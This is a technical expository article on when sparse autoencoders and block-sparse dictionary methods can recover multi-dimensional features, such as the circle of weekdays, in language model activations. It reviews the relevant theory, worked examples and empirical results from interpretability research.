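# When sparse dictionary learning can recover multi-dimensional features in neural network activations

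## Sparse autoencoders, multi-dimensional features and the meaning of recovery

Sparse dictionary learning methods represent each vector in a data set as a weighted sum of a few directions, called atoms, chosen from a large shared set called the dictionary. The methods come from signal processing and models of vision, and in the 2020s researchers began using them to analyze the internal states of neural networks. They hope that each atom will match something the network represents, such as a language or a grammatical role. Some of what networks represent seems to need more than one direction. In several language models, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which spans two dimensions. Newer methods therefore group atoms into blocks, each spanning a small subspace, and switch whole blocks on and off. These methods might find the subspaces the network uses, or they might find others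 that also reconstruct the data well. Mathematicians studied when such methods find the true subspaces long before anyone applied them to language models, and much of that work carries over.

### Activations, superposition and the sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model computes a list of d numbers, called an activation, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. The width d is fixed for each model and is 768 in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in these numbers.

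Single neurons often respond in several unrelated contexts, so features do not seem to match neurons one to one. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed explanation called superposition, in which the network has more features than dimensions and stores them along overlapping directions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. With more than d features, some directions cannot be perpendicular, so reading off one feature picks up some interference from the others. Superposition is therefore useful only when few features are active at a time.

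If activations really are sums of a few directions from a long list, one can try to work out the list from many activations. The sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for trying. It consists of two maps. Leaving out constant offsets, the encoder computes a code z from the activation x, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from the code:

z = σ(Wx),  x̂ = Dz

Here σ is a nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the atoms, and z holds one coefficient per atom. There are usually many more atoms than activation dimensions. One autoencoder for Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, sixteen times the number of dimensions.

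Training adjusts both maps to make the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping most coefficients at zero. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features* does this with an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to the loss. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still combines a reconstruction term with a sparsity term. The atoms have to keep unit length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by stretching the atoms and shrinking the coefficients. Another common rule, TopK, keeps the k largest coefficients for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Both rules treat each atom separately, so a feature that the autoencoder captures cleanly is one number times one direction.

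### The weekday circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that break this pattern by clustering the atoms of sparse autoencoders. In both GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found clusters whose reconstructions place the seven days of the week in order around a circle. The circle appears in the second and third principal components, the axes along which the points vary most after the first. The first component tracks intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

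A single direction would lose part of the week's circular structure. If Monday is at angle zero and each day is a seventh of a turn after the last, the first coordinate, the cosine of the angle, is the same for Tuesday and Sunday, for Wednesday and Saturday, and for Thursday and Friday. Only the second coordinate differs between the days in each pair. A tilted axis could give all seven days different values, but no arrangement on a line puts every day next to both of its neighbours in the week.

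Engels and colleagues also checked whether models use the circle. They gave three models 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B 29 and GPT-2 only 8. In Mistral and Llama, they edited the activation at the day's token by moving its position on the circle to that of another day and setting everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the layer's whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the circle but can't do the arithmetic, so finding the circle in a model doesn't show that the model uses it for this task.

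### When a feature is irreducibly multi-dimensional

Anyone can plot two unrelated features on a pair of axes and call the result two-dimensional. To rule this out, Engels and colleagues test the distribution of a feature's values over the inputs on which the feature is active. Rotate and shift the coordinates in any way, and split them into two parts, u and v. The feature is reducible if some choice makes the distribution p meet at least one of two conditions:

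- Separable: p(u, v) = p(u) p(v), so that u and v are statistically independent.
- Mixture: p(u, v) = w p(u) δ(v) + (1 − w) q(u, v), so that a share w of the probability, strictly between 0 and 1, sits where v is exactly zero, and the remainder q lies elsewhere.

If no rotation and shift will do it, the feature is irreducible.

Two one-dimensional features that fire independently are separable if both are always present, because their joint distribution factorises. The paper's example is the latitude and longitude of named places, which it assumes are independent. Sparse features can be independent across all inputs but dependent across the active inputs, which are the only ones the test uses. For example, if two features each fire independently on 1% of inputs, and the pair counts as active when at least one fires, then within the active inputs one must be on whenever the other is off. The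 pair still meets the mixture condition, because v is exactly zero on about half of the active inputs and both features fire on only about 0.5% of them.

Two features that never fire together, such as detectors for two breeds of dog, are dependent, because when one is on, the other is off. A test of independence alone would therefore wrongly classify them as a single two-dimensional feature. They count as a mixture, because every point lies on one of two axes and each axis has nonzero probability.

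Points spread evenly around a circle satisfy neither condition. Since u² + v² = 1, knowing u determines v up to its sign. This holds after any rotation about the centre, so u and v are never independent. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so every line has probability zero.

The definition concerns distributions, so it can disagree with what the geometry suggests. A Gaussian cloud that fills a plane is always separable, because some rotation aligns its axes with the coordinates, so two coordinates that always switch on together can still be reducible. Seven equally likely points at the corners of a heptagon would strictly be a mixture, since a line through two corners holds two sevenths of the probability. Real activations never meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come to each. Their separability index is the smallest mutual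 information between u and v over all rotations, which they estimate for planes using 1,000 angles. Their mixture index is the largest share of points that fit in a thin band around some line. On two synthetic test clouds, the band held 64% of the points in a likely mixture and 18% in an unlikely one. Among 1,000 clusters of GPT-2 atoms, the weekday cluster ranked ninth on a score that combines the two indices.

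Both indices are purely statistical, so they cannot show that a model treats the plane as a unit. The evidence for that claim has to come from the interventions.

### The block-sparse model of activations

Most theory of recovery for such features starts from one equation:

x = Σ D_g z_g + ε, summed over the active blocks g

The dictionary has G blocks, of which s are active in a given activation. D_g is a d × b matrix whose columns are the atoms of block g, assumed here to be orthonormal (unit length and perpendicular to each other). The vector z_g holds the b coordinates of the activation within that block's subspace, and ε is noise. Setting b = 1 gives the ordinary model with one direction per feature. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) describes the selection as "sparse across concepts, but dense within each one".

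Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, allow features to have different dimensions and require the overlap between any two subspaces to be small. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, leave out the noise and, to keep their analysis tractable, assume that the subspaces are exactly perpendicular. This assumption is strong because the dimensions of perpendicular subspaces cannot add up to more than d. It therefore rules out superposition as defined by Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, who use the word for exactly the case where the dimensions add up to more than d.

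In one of their training runs on GPT-2, with d = 768, Dalili and Mahdavi used G = 4,096 blocks of b = 6 atoms and let s = 20 blocks be active at a time. The dictionary therefore had 24,576 atoms in a 768-dimensional space, with 120 coefficients in use for each activation.

"Dimension" has two easily confused meanings in this literature. A circle is one-dimensional as a curve, because a single angle locates any point on it, but the smallest subspace that contains a circle centered at the origin is a two-dimensional plane. The block size b has to match the dimension of the subspace, whatever the dimension of the curve. A circle that doesn't lie in any plane through the origin needs b = 3, and so does the weekday cone. The gap between the two dimensions can be much larger. The points with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ) form a single closed curve, but the smallest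 subspace that contains them has six dimensions, two for each cosine and sine pair.

So a feature with few degrees of freedom need not fit in a small block. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) say in *Structuring Sparsity* that assuming a small subspace is stricter than assuming few degrees of freedom. They expect trained networks to satisfy the stricter assumption because large subspaces would have to overlap and so interfere. Their argument about what training favours is plausible, and they present the whole model as a hypothesis about activations.

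Finding the subspace also does not determine how the data are arranged within it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday points behave more like seven separate states than like a continuous ring, but seven points on a circle span the same plane as the whole circle.

### Three tasks that go by the name of recovery

Suppose first that we know the true dictionary. We still need to find which blocks are active in a given activation, and with what coordinates. This is support recovery, a problem in compressed sensing, the part of signal processing that solves for sparse unknowns from too few equations. An activation gives d equations, and the code has bG unknowns, so infinitely many codes fit unless we require sparsity.

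Eldar, Kuppinger and Bölcskei (2009), in *Compressed Sensing of Block-Sparse Signals*, define a vector as block s-sparse when at most s of its blocks are non-zero. Without noise, each activation has at most one block s-sparse code if and only if D sends no non-zero block 2s-sparse vector to zero. If two different block s-sparse codes gave the same activation, their difference would be a non-zero block 2s-sparse vector that D sends to zero. Conversely, any such vector is the difference of two distinct block s-sparse codes, which D maps to the same activation.

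Even if the code is unique, it can be hard to find. With 4,096 blocks and 20 active, there are about 7 × 10⁵³ sets of blocks to try, and the selection problem is NP-hard in general. The useful theorems in compressed sensing give conditions on D under which fast methods still find the right set.

The dictionary of a neural network is unknown, and dictionary learning is the task of finding it from the activations. Identifiability theory concerns whether the data admit only one answer. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, answer an idealized version of this question for b = 1. They assume that the true dictionary meets the uniqueness condition above and that the codes are numerous and varied enough. Under these assumptions, any other dictionary of the same size that reproduces the data exactly, with codes at least as sparse,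 has the same atoms up to order and scale, whichever algorithm found it. The result requires exact reproduction, but a sparse autoencoder trained on a real model always leaves some error.

The remaining task is to train an encoder that computes the code in a single pass. Researchers call such an encoder amortised because it learns to do inference once, during training, whereas a solver starts afresh on every input. The theorems do not cover such an encoder, even when the dictionary is perfect.

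One of Fel and colleagues' designs scores each block by the length of the activation's projection onto its subspace and keeps the s highest-scoring blocks. Suppose s = 2. Block A is active with a contribution of length 10, and block B is active with a perpendicular contribution of length 1. Block C is inactive and perpendicular to B, but the angle between A's contribution and C's subspace has a cosine of 0.2. The scores are 10 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, so the encoder keeps A and C. A step-by-step solver with the same dictionary would pick A, subtract its contribution, score what is left and find B. An encoder with free weights can do better than plain projection, but no linear map can cancel all the interference once bG exceeds d, because it would have to recover bG independent numbers from only d.

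The encoder and decoder learn together by gradient descent on a non-convex loss, so a proof about the loss's global minimum does not show that training reaches it. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the best solution for a single feature in isolation uses one block that spans the right subspace, but for activations with several features at once, they leave correct selection by the encoder outside their scope. Bhalla and colleagues likewise prove their recovery theorem for an idealised sparse decoder, and discuss the gap between it and a trained encoder separately. Compressed sensing covers recovery with a known dictionary, and identifiability theory covers what the data determine, but neither establishes that a trained encoder will select the right blocks.

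### What recovery can mean at best

Even a perfect method could not return the original matrices. Renumbering the blocks changes nothing in the sum. Nor does changing the basis inside a block, since for any invertible b × b matrix Q

D_g z_g = (D_g Q)(Q⁻¹ z_g)

The new atoms D_g Q with the new coordinates Q⁻¹ z_g give the same contribution to every activation. If the atoms must stay orthonormal, Q can only be a rotation or a reflection, which still leaves infinitely many choices when b is 2 or more. When b = 1, Q is a single number, and only the order and scale of the atoms remain ambiguous, as in Hillar and Sommer's theorem.

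Two training runs on the same model could therefore both find the weekday plane but place their first atoms differently, one through Monday and the other through Tuesday. The individual atoms would differ, but neither dictionary would be wrong. A fair comparison uses a quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of basis, such as the projection matrix D_g D_gᵀ, which is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace. Fel and colleagues similarly conclude that a sparsity rule that respects the subspace should depend on a block's coordinates only through their length ‖z_g‖, which rotation doesn't change. A single atom within a block therefore has no meaning of its own unless a further assumption determines its direction.

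### Two senses of sample complexity

Both bodies of theory guarantee recovery from enough samples, but they define a sample differently. In compressed sensing, a sample is one measurement of one signal. For a neural network, the signal is the sparse code and the measurements are the d numbers in the activation, so the sample complexity determines how large the width d must be. For ordinary sparsity, Hillar and Sommer quote the standard requirement, which is d ≥ C s log(G/s) in the present notation, for some constant C. The width can therefore be far smaller than the number of atoms, provided that few atoms are active.

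In dictionary learning, a sample is a whole activation, and sample complexity is the number n of activations needed to determine the dictionary. Analysts can increase n by running the model on more text, but they cannot change the activation dimension d, which the model's designers fixed. If d is too small for an activation to determine its own code, increasing n does not help.

Raising n takes more computing time, because every activation requires a pass through the model. Engels and colleagues spent about 60 hours collecting activations from Mistral 7B on a billion tokens, and another 36 hours training autoencoders on them. Dalili and Mahdavi found that, for the same model, producing the activations for a million tokens took about 25 times as long as their autoencoder's forward and backward passes over them.

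## What ordinary sparse autoencoders do with a multi-dimensional feature

An ordinary sparse autoencoder has no blocks, so it has to represent a plane with separate atoms. Two perpendicular atoms are enough to reconstruct every point in the plane. Training often produces more than two, and the number depends on the sparsity rule, the shape of the feature and the encoder.

### A circle under an L1 penalty

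Suppose a feature's values lie evenly around a circle of radius 1. For each point x, let the code z be the one that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + 0.1 ‖z‖₁

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. To keep the arithmetic short, coefficients may be positive or negative. (A ReLU encoder allows no negative coefficients, so it would need an extra, opposite atom for each atom below.)

With two perpendicular atoms along the axes, the point at 45 degrees has coordinates (0.707, 0.707). The best code shrinks each coordinate by the penalty weight, 0.1, to 0.607. This leaves an error of 0.1 in each coordinate, so half the squared error is 0.01. The penalty is 0.1 × (0.607 + 0.607) = 0.121, and the total loss is 0.131.

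If we add a third atom at 45 degrees, it can represent the point alone, with a coefficient of 0.9. Half the squared error is then 0.005 and the penalty is 0.09, for a total loss of 0.095. The extra atom reduces the loss at this point by more than a quarter, even though the two original atoms already spanned the plane.

The reduction in loss comes from how the L1 penalty measures length. The point is at distance 1 from the origin, but its two coordinates add up to 1.414. An atom that points straight at it reduces the sum to 1. Points on the axes have a loss of 0.095 from the start, and each further atom brings the loss on another part of the circle closer to that level. With four evenly spaced atoms, the highest loss on the circle is 0.102. With eight it is 0.097, and with sixteen it is 0.0954. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero. If the penalty were on the Euclidean length of the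 coefficient pair, every point would have the same loss with two atoms, and adding a third would not reduce it.

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the same holds in any subspace of dimension b ≥ 2. They assume that the feature's values are spread evenly over a sphere of radius t, that b perpendicular atoms span the subspace, and that the penalty weight λ is below t/√b. Adding a unit-length atom in any other direction within the subspace then strictly lowers the average loss, provided every input gets its best possible code.

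The proof uses the error that the original atoms leave. In the circle example, this error is (0.1, 0.1), which has a component of 0.141 along the diagonal atom. Raising the diagonal atom's coefficient from zero initially reduces the error term at a rate of 0.141 per unit, while the penalty grows at only 0.1 per unit. Every direction off the axes has coordinates whose absolute values add up to more than 1, so the error term also falls faster than the penalty grows wherever the signs of the point's coordinates match those of the new atom. Elsewhere the new coefficient can stay at zero, which leaves the loss unchanged. The proof keeps the old coefficients fixed, so it guarantees only a small reduction in the loss. At the 45-degree point, the guaranteed reduction is 0.0009, while the actual reduction is 0.036.

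Gradient descent does not add atoms, but real dictionaries already have far more than are needed to represent any one feature. Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed size containing the b perpendicular atoms and some exact copies of them. Turning one copy towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, however small the turn, so this dictionary is not even a local minimum.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, studied the opposite extreme, where width is effectively unlimited. With non-negative codes and at least n(n+1)/2 atoms for n activations, L1 dictionary learning can be rewritten as a convex problem. In this limit, every ray in the data (a direction together with its positive multiples) gets its own atom. A million activations would require about 5 × 10¹¹ atoms, so no real autoencoder comes near the limit. Still, the result means that under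 the L1 objective, a circle has no natural number of atoms below one per direction in the data.

### When fewer atoms may fire than the feature has dimensions

TopK doesn't penalize the size of the coefficients, so none of this shows that TopK training must split a feature. If k = 2, two perpendicular atoms reconstruct every point on the circle exactly, and a third doesn't improve the reconstruction. If k = 1, each point has to lie close to the line through one of the atoms. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius then requires 16 evenly spaced atoms, and keeping it below 1% requires 158.

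Dalili and Mahdavi generalise this count. Let a feature of dimension b take values that fill some patch of a sphere of radius t, and let at most k < b atoms fire for each value. To keep the error at or below ε everywhere, the number of atoms M must satisfy

M ≥ C (t/ε)^((b−k)/k)

where C depends on b, k and the size of the patch. The proof compares areas. M atoms offer at most kMᵏ ways to choose up to k of them. Each choice spans a subspace of at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that subspace form a thin band, whose area is at most a constant times (ε/t)^(b−k). The bands together have to cover the patch, so Mᵏ must grow at least as fast as (t/ε)^(b−k).

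For a six-dimensional feature with k = 1, the exponent is 5, so cutting the error tenfold multiplies the bound by 100,000. With k = 3 the factor is 10, and with k = 5 it is about 1.6. At k = 6 the bound vanishes, because six atoms can reconstruct the feature exactly.

The assumption that values fill a patch of the sphere excludes some of the features that motivated the theory. If each weekday has one fixed direction, seven atoms represent the week exactly with k = 1. A closed curve that winds through six dimensions does not fill a patch of a five-dimensional sphere either, and the number of single atoms needed to cover it grows only in proportion to 1/ε.

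The k in the theorem also differs from the k in TopK, because it limits how many atoms may fire for one feature, whereas TopK limits the total for the whole activation, commonly to between 64 and 256. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to noisy activations with several active features by adding the noise and the interference to ε. But this version requires the total number of active atoms to be smaller than the dimension of a single feature. A plane has only two dimensions, so ordinary TopK settings are far above this limit.

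A shared budget can still be too small when the active features together need more than k coordinates. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this on synthetic activations of width 768, each the sum of four features drawn from 256, with dimensions from 1 to 16. They trained TopK autoencoders with 4,096 atoms and counted how many atoms made up 90% of the contributions within each feature's subspace. With k = 64, the count was 8.1 for four-dimensional features and 31.8 for sixteen-dimensional ones. That is about two atoms per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one atom for positive values and another for negative values, so TopK did not fragment features at this budget. With k = 32, the count stayed near 8 for four-dimensional features but rose to 647 for sixteen-dimensional ones, and the share of variance explained within those larger subspaces fell from 93% to 47%.

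Engels and colleagues give an informal reason to expect some splitting even without such a shortage. If only two atoms span the plane of an irreducible feature, both must fire for most of its values. With more atoms, fewer need to fire at once, which lowers any penalty that counts active atoms. Under TopK, the freed slot can go to another feature.

### Why compact capture is still possible

Bhalla and colleagues prove a result that seems to suggest the opposite. They define an autoencoder as capturing a feature if one fixed group of at most b atoms reconstructs all of the feature's values to within a small error. Suppose that some b atoms in the dictionary span the feature's subspace, and that the dictionary's coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, is below 1/(2b − 1). If the reconstruction error is small, an ideal sparse decoder captures the feature with an error of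 the same order.

The decoder in the theorem is orthogonal matching pursuit, a step-by-step solver that refits all its coefficients after picking each atom. When coherence is low, two sparse codes that give almost the same activation must put almost the same weight on each atom. One sparse code for the activation uses only the b spanning atoms, so the decoder's code cannot put much weight on any other atom.

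The coherence limit is 1/3 for a plane, 1/5 for a three-dimensional subspace and 1/11 for a six-dimensional one. It excludes exactly the atoms that lower the L1 penalty. In the circle example, the diagonal atom has a cosine of 0.707 with each axis, which exceeds the limit of 1/3. No third atom in the plane can meet the limit, because any three lines in a plane include two that meet at 60 degrees or less, giving a cosine of at least 1/2. In general, any b + 1 directions in b dimensions include a pair whose absolute cosine is at least 1/b, which exceeds the limit of 1/(2b − 1). A dictionary that meets the condition therefore has exactly b atoms in the feature's subspace.

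So the two theorems are compatible. Bhalla and colleagues show that a suitable dictionary can represent the feature compactly, while Dalili and Mahdavi show that, under an L1 penalty, a dictionary with spare atoms can reach a lower loss by becoming unsuitable for this.

### Tiling by trained autoencoders

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on points from a unit circle. As the dictionary grew from 4 to 8 to 24 atoms, each atom fired on a shorter arc. The loss levelled off only after dozens of atoms were representing the circle. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling slowly at 10,000 atoms.

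The result changed when the points also varied in their distance from the origin. With radii between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about 2b atoms, which suggests one positive and one negative atom per axis. Autoencoders with JumpReLU, which sets every value below a threshold to zero, behaved the same way.

Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem does not explain the difference, because with the best codes, extra atoms lower the L1 penalty at each of these radii and therefore also on average. The encoder is a more likely explanation. An atom in a ReLU autoencoder fires when the activation's projection onto some direction exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, a point at radius 1 triggers the atom only within 26 degrees of that direction. At radius 2 the atom fires within 63 degrees, and at radius 0.5 it never fires. One threshold therefore cannot select the same narrow arc at every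 radius, although an ideal decoder could. Michaud and colleagues regard the varying radius as the more realistic case because the weekday feature also varies in intensity.

Splitting a common feature can also leave fewer atoms for rare ones. Michaud and colleagues model training as dividing M atoms among features to minimize the total loss. The i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a feature with m atoms falls as m^−β. If β is larger than α, the number of features that receive at least one atom grows in proportion to M. If β is smaller, it grows only as M^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the number of features found per atom tends to zero as M grows. In their simulation with α = 0.5, only the most common feature was a manifold (a smooth curve or surface), and every other feature needed a single atom. With β far below α, 100 million atoms covered only 3 million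 features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real autoencoders are in this regime. β was about 0.05 for hollow spheres but effectively infinite when the radii varied. Their two estimates of α are even weaker. The first, which they call highly speculative, uses the exponents for how language models improve with size, 0.07 to 0.34. The second uses how often atoms fire in Gemma Scope, a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They read α ≈ 0.5 to 0.7 from slopes of −0.57 to −0.74, but under their own definition the slope is −(1 + α), which would make α negative.

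They also looked directly for crowded atoms and found that few atoms in Gemma Scope had a neighbour at a very high cosine similarity. Some autoencoders had between 10 and 100 atoms with a neighbour above 0.97. In the one autoencoder they examined, every such neighbour was dead, meaning that it never fired on 250 million tokens. This is evidence against very large numbers of atoms crowding onto low-dimensional features, but it does not exclude moderate tiling, because atoms spaced evenly around a circle have neighbours above 0.97 only when there are at least 26 of them.

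Bhalla and colleagues first measured capture on synthetic data. They placed 48 manifolds, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space and made each activation by adding points from four of them. They trained TopK autoencoders with 512 atoms at nine values of k from 3 to 25. For each manifold, they selected as many atoms as its subspace has dimensions, removed all others from the code, and measured how much of the manifold's variance the remaining atoms explained.

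They describe three outcomes:

- **Capture:** the same few atoms fire across the whole manifold.
- **Shattering:** different atoms fire in different regions, with little overlap.
- **Dilution:** many overlapping atoms fire in each region, and no group as small as the subspace's dimension accounts for the whole.

The paper calls shattering and dilution two forms of tiling. In the synthetic data, small k gave shattering, large k gave dilution, and capture was best near k = 4. This peak is odd because four of these manifolds together span about ten dimensions on average, so counting coordinates would put the best k near ten.

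The dilution at large k also seems to disagree with Dalili and Mahdavi's finding of about two atoms per dimension at an ample budget, but the two measures differ. Dalili and Mahdavi stop counting once the largest contributions reach 90%, so their count would miss a tail of weak, redundant atoms. Bhalla and colleagues count every atom that fires on at least 10% of a manifold's points, after dropping its weakest activations.

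Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained five kinds of autoencoder on activations of width 4,096 from layer 19, with 32,768 or 65,536 atoms, and applied the same test to concepts such as colours, temperatures, ages and years. The explained variance kept rising well past the number of atoms that each manifold's dimension requires. Most autoencoders had some atoms that fired on years with a particular final digit and others that carried information about the decade. Single atoms responded to single days of the week.

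The five kinds of autoencoder included TopK and BatchTopK, which don't use an L1 penalty, so that penalty cannot be the only cause of splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi report related redundancy in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The geometry was preserved despite the splitting. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual atoms matched poorly across autoencoders, but the codes for points on a given manifold matched well.

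### Finding the group after training

If a feature's atoms are scattered through the dictionary, an analyst can try to collect them afterwards. Engels and colleagues do this by grouping atoms that point in similar directions. In the simpler of their two methods, they link every pair of atoms whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold and treat each connected set as a cluster. They then rebuild activations from one cluster at a time and look for irreducible shapes. This is how they found the weekday circle, along with circles for months and for the years of the twentieth century.

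Interventions indicate that the weekday plane found by clustering in layer 8 of Mistral 7B is more than an artefact of the autoencoder. Engels and colleagues repeated their weekday intervention within this plane and measured the change in the model's preference between the old and new answers. A more negative score means a stronger effect. The clustered plane scored −2.01, against −2.58 for a plane fitted directly to weekday prompts at that layer. When they reused both planes at layer 6, the clustered plane still scored −2.32, while the fitted plane had almost no effect.

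Clustering atoms by direction works only if the autoencoder has split the feature finely enough. Two perpendicular atoms that capture a plane perfectly have a cosine of zero, so the method puts them in different clusters. At a cosine threshold of 0.5, atoms evenly spaced around a circle end up in one cluster only if there are more than six. A lower threshold can group more widely spaced atoms but is more likely to link unrelated features.

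A low cosine between atoms also doesn't guarantee a low overlap between the subspaces they span. For example, two planes might each have two perpendicular atoms, with a cosine of 0.3 between every atom in one and every atom in the other. The direction halfway between the two atoms in one plane then has a cosine of 0.6 with the halfway direction in the other. The ranking of clusters is also sensitive to how the two irreducibility scores are combined. The months cluster in GPT-2 ranked 28th of 1,000 under one method and 105th under another. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable multi-dimensional features and could not tell whether few exist or their method misses them.

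Bhalla and colleagues group atoms by when they fire. They replace each coefficient with a_i = +1 if atom i is active and −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists first used to describe magnets:

p(a) ∝ exp( Σ J_ij a_i a_j + Σ h_i a_i )

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms and the second over single atoms. The term h_i accounts for how often an atom fires overall. The coupling J_ij is zero exactly when atoms i and j are independent given all the others, so two atoms correlated only through a third have zero coupling. Couplings are positive between the atoms of a captured feature, which fire together, and negative between those of a shattered feature, which exclude each other. An algorithm then looks for groups of atoms with strong couplings of either sign.

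In a small test with three atoms each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, these couplings clearly separated the concepts. A simpler measure of how often one atom fires when another does also separated them, but the cosines between atoms did not. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole BatchTopK autoencoder for Llama. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements.

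Grouping features after training is least reliable under dilution, which Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama. Positive and negative couplings then mix within one feature, and the groups lose their clear boundaries. Bhalla and colleagues call this grouping "a workaround, not a solution".

Firing patterns can also suggest a multi-dimensional feature where none exists. Detectors for different dog breeds are a mixture rather than a multi-dimensional feature, but they have strongly negative couplings, like the atoms of a shattered circle. Separate features that often occur together, such as the month and year in a date, can have a real positive coupling. Bhalla and colleagues therefore check whether each group's codes fill only a few dimensions. This check removes the dog breeds if their codes spread over many dimensions, but two features that merely occur together would pass because their codes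 fill only two.

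## How group penalties select subspaces instead of directions

Grouping atoms after training is hard partly because the training objective doesn't keep a feature's atoms together. The alternative is to fix the groups before training and penalise each group as a whole.

### The group lasso penalty and its shrinkage rule

The group lasso penalty adds up the Euclidean lengths of the blocks' coefficient vectors:

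λ Σ ‖z_g‖, summed over all G blocks

Statisticians developed the group penalty for regression problems in which some variables belong together. *The Benefit of Group Sparsity* (Huang and Zhang, 2009) describes such variables as tending "to be zeros or nonzeros simultaneously". When each block has only one coefficient (b = 1), the block's length is that coefficient's absolute value, and the penalty is the ordinary L1 penalty.

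Its effect on a single block with orthonormal atoms takes a few lines to derive. Write u = D_gᵀx for the activation's coordinates in the block's subspace. The part of x outside the subspace adds the same error whatever the code, so the best z minimises

½‖u − z‖² + λ‖z‖

All vectors z of length r have the same penalty, and the one closest to u points the same way as u. Only r is left to choose, and the loss is ½(‖u‖ − r)² + λr. This is smallest at r = ‖u‖ − λ, or at r = 0 if ‖u‖ is below λ. The solution is therefore

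z = max(1 − λ/‖u‖, 0) · u

The rule that Fel and colleagues call the block soft-threshold multiplies all of a block's coefficients by the same factor or sets them all to zero. *On the convergence of group-sparse autoencoders* (Theodosis, Tankala and colleagues, 2021) calls it "Group ReLU" because it resembles a ReLU applied to the block's length. If the blocks are perpendicular, the rule gives the exact solution for each. If they aren't, the best code for one block depends on the others, and a solver has to apply the rule repeatedly.

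The L1 penalty shrinks each coordinate separately, which changes a point's direction as well as its length. With λ = 0.1, it moves a point at 30 degrees on the unit circle to 27.6 degrees, and it moves any point within 5.7 degrees of an axis onto that axis. The group penalty shortens the point but keeps its angle, so on the weekday circle, where the angle encodes the day, it would reduce the intensity without changing the day.

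Rotating the basis inside a block also leaves the penalty unchanged, because rotation preserves length. If the atoms turn by 45 degrees, the coordinates (1, 0) become (0.707, 0.707) up to sign. Their length is still 1, but the sum of their absolute values rises to 1.414. Rotation doesn't change the number of active blocks either, since a block counts as active when its length is above zero. Stretching the atoms does lower the penalty, as it does under L1, so designs still have to limit the atoms' scale.

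### Why one block costs no more than infinitely many atoms

On the unit circle with λ = 0.1, the group lasso with one block of two atoms has a loss of 0.095 at every angle. Under the L1 penalty, the loss approaches 0.095 at every angle only as atoms fill the circle.

Group penalties select subspaces instead of directions because of their geometry. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) builds penalties from the convex hull of a set of atoms, the smallest convex shape that contains them. The penalty on a point is the factor by which the hull must be scaled to reach it. *Semidefinite representations of gauge functions for structured low-rank matrix decomposition* (2016) describes this factor as the smallest total weight with which atoms can add up to the point. If the set contains every dictionary atom and its negative, that total is the L1 penalty.

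Two perpendicular atoms and their negatives form the corners of a square. At 45 degrees, the square's edge is only 0.707 from the centre, so the square must grow by a factor of 1.414 to reach the circle. Four evenly spaced atoms and their negatives form an octagon, which must grow by a factor of at most 1.082, and sixteen form a 32-sided polygon, which must grow by at most 1.005. For the group lasso, the atoms are all the unit vectors in the block's subspace, so their convex hull is already the full disc. The block stores only two atoms, but its penalty is the same as if the dictionary had an atom at every angle.

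A further atom in the plane would lie inside the disc or on its edge, so it could not enlarge the hull or lower the penalty. A second block spanning the same plane would also leave the penalty unchanged, because if two copies each supply half of a point's contribution, their lengths add up to the same total. The group lasso removes the incentive to split a feature, but it does not penalise redundant blocks. Counting active blocks penalises two copies that are active on the same point, but not two copies that each represent a different part of the circle.

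### Counting blocks as the most probable decoding

Fel and colleagues derive the block count from a probabilistic model in which the dictionary is known and each block is active independently with probability p. An active block's coordinates are uniformly distributed over a ball of radius R and volume V. The activation x is the sum of the active blocks' contributions plus Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each direction. The task is to find the most probable code z given x.

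By Bayes' rule, the log-probability of a code is, up to a constant, the sum of three kinds of term. The reconstruction error contributes −‖x − Dz‖²/2σ². Each inactive block contributes log(1 − p), and each active block contributes log p − log V. Changing the sign and multiplying by σ² gives a quantity to minimise:

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), where λ = σ² log((1 − p)V/p)

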